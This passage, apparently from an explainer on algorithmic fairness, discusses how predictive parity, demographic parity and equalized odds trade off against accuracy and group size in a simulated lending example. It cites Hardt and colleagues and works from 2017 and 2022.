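The cost of enforcing predictive parity depends on base rates and group sizes as well as on how well the score predicts, so the measure does not fit this table. In the simulated lending example, both groups lost some profitable loans, and the smaller group lost its safest ones.

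*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) shows that group size also affects how far each group's cut-off should move under demographic parity to preserve accuracy. Moving a large group's cut-off affects more decisions, so a small group's cut-off will often move further. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) measures the total loss by how closely the outcome being predicted aligns with the protected attribute.

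Hardt and colleagues point out that equalized odds gives the decision-maker a much stronger reason than equal recall does to improve its predictions for a small group. Even if D had only ten applicants, the lender would have to treat C's 1,000 applicants as if its scores for them were no better than its scores for D. But the lender might find it cheaper to stop serving D. Until it improves the accuracy of its scores for D, good applicants in C also lose loans they would have repaid.
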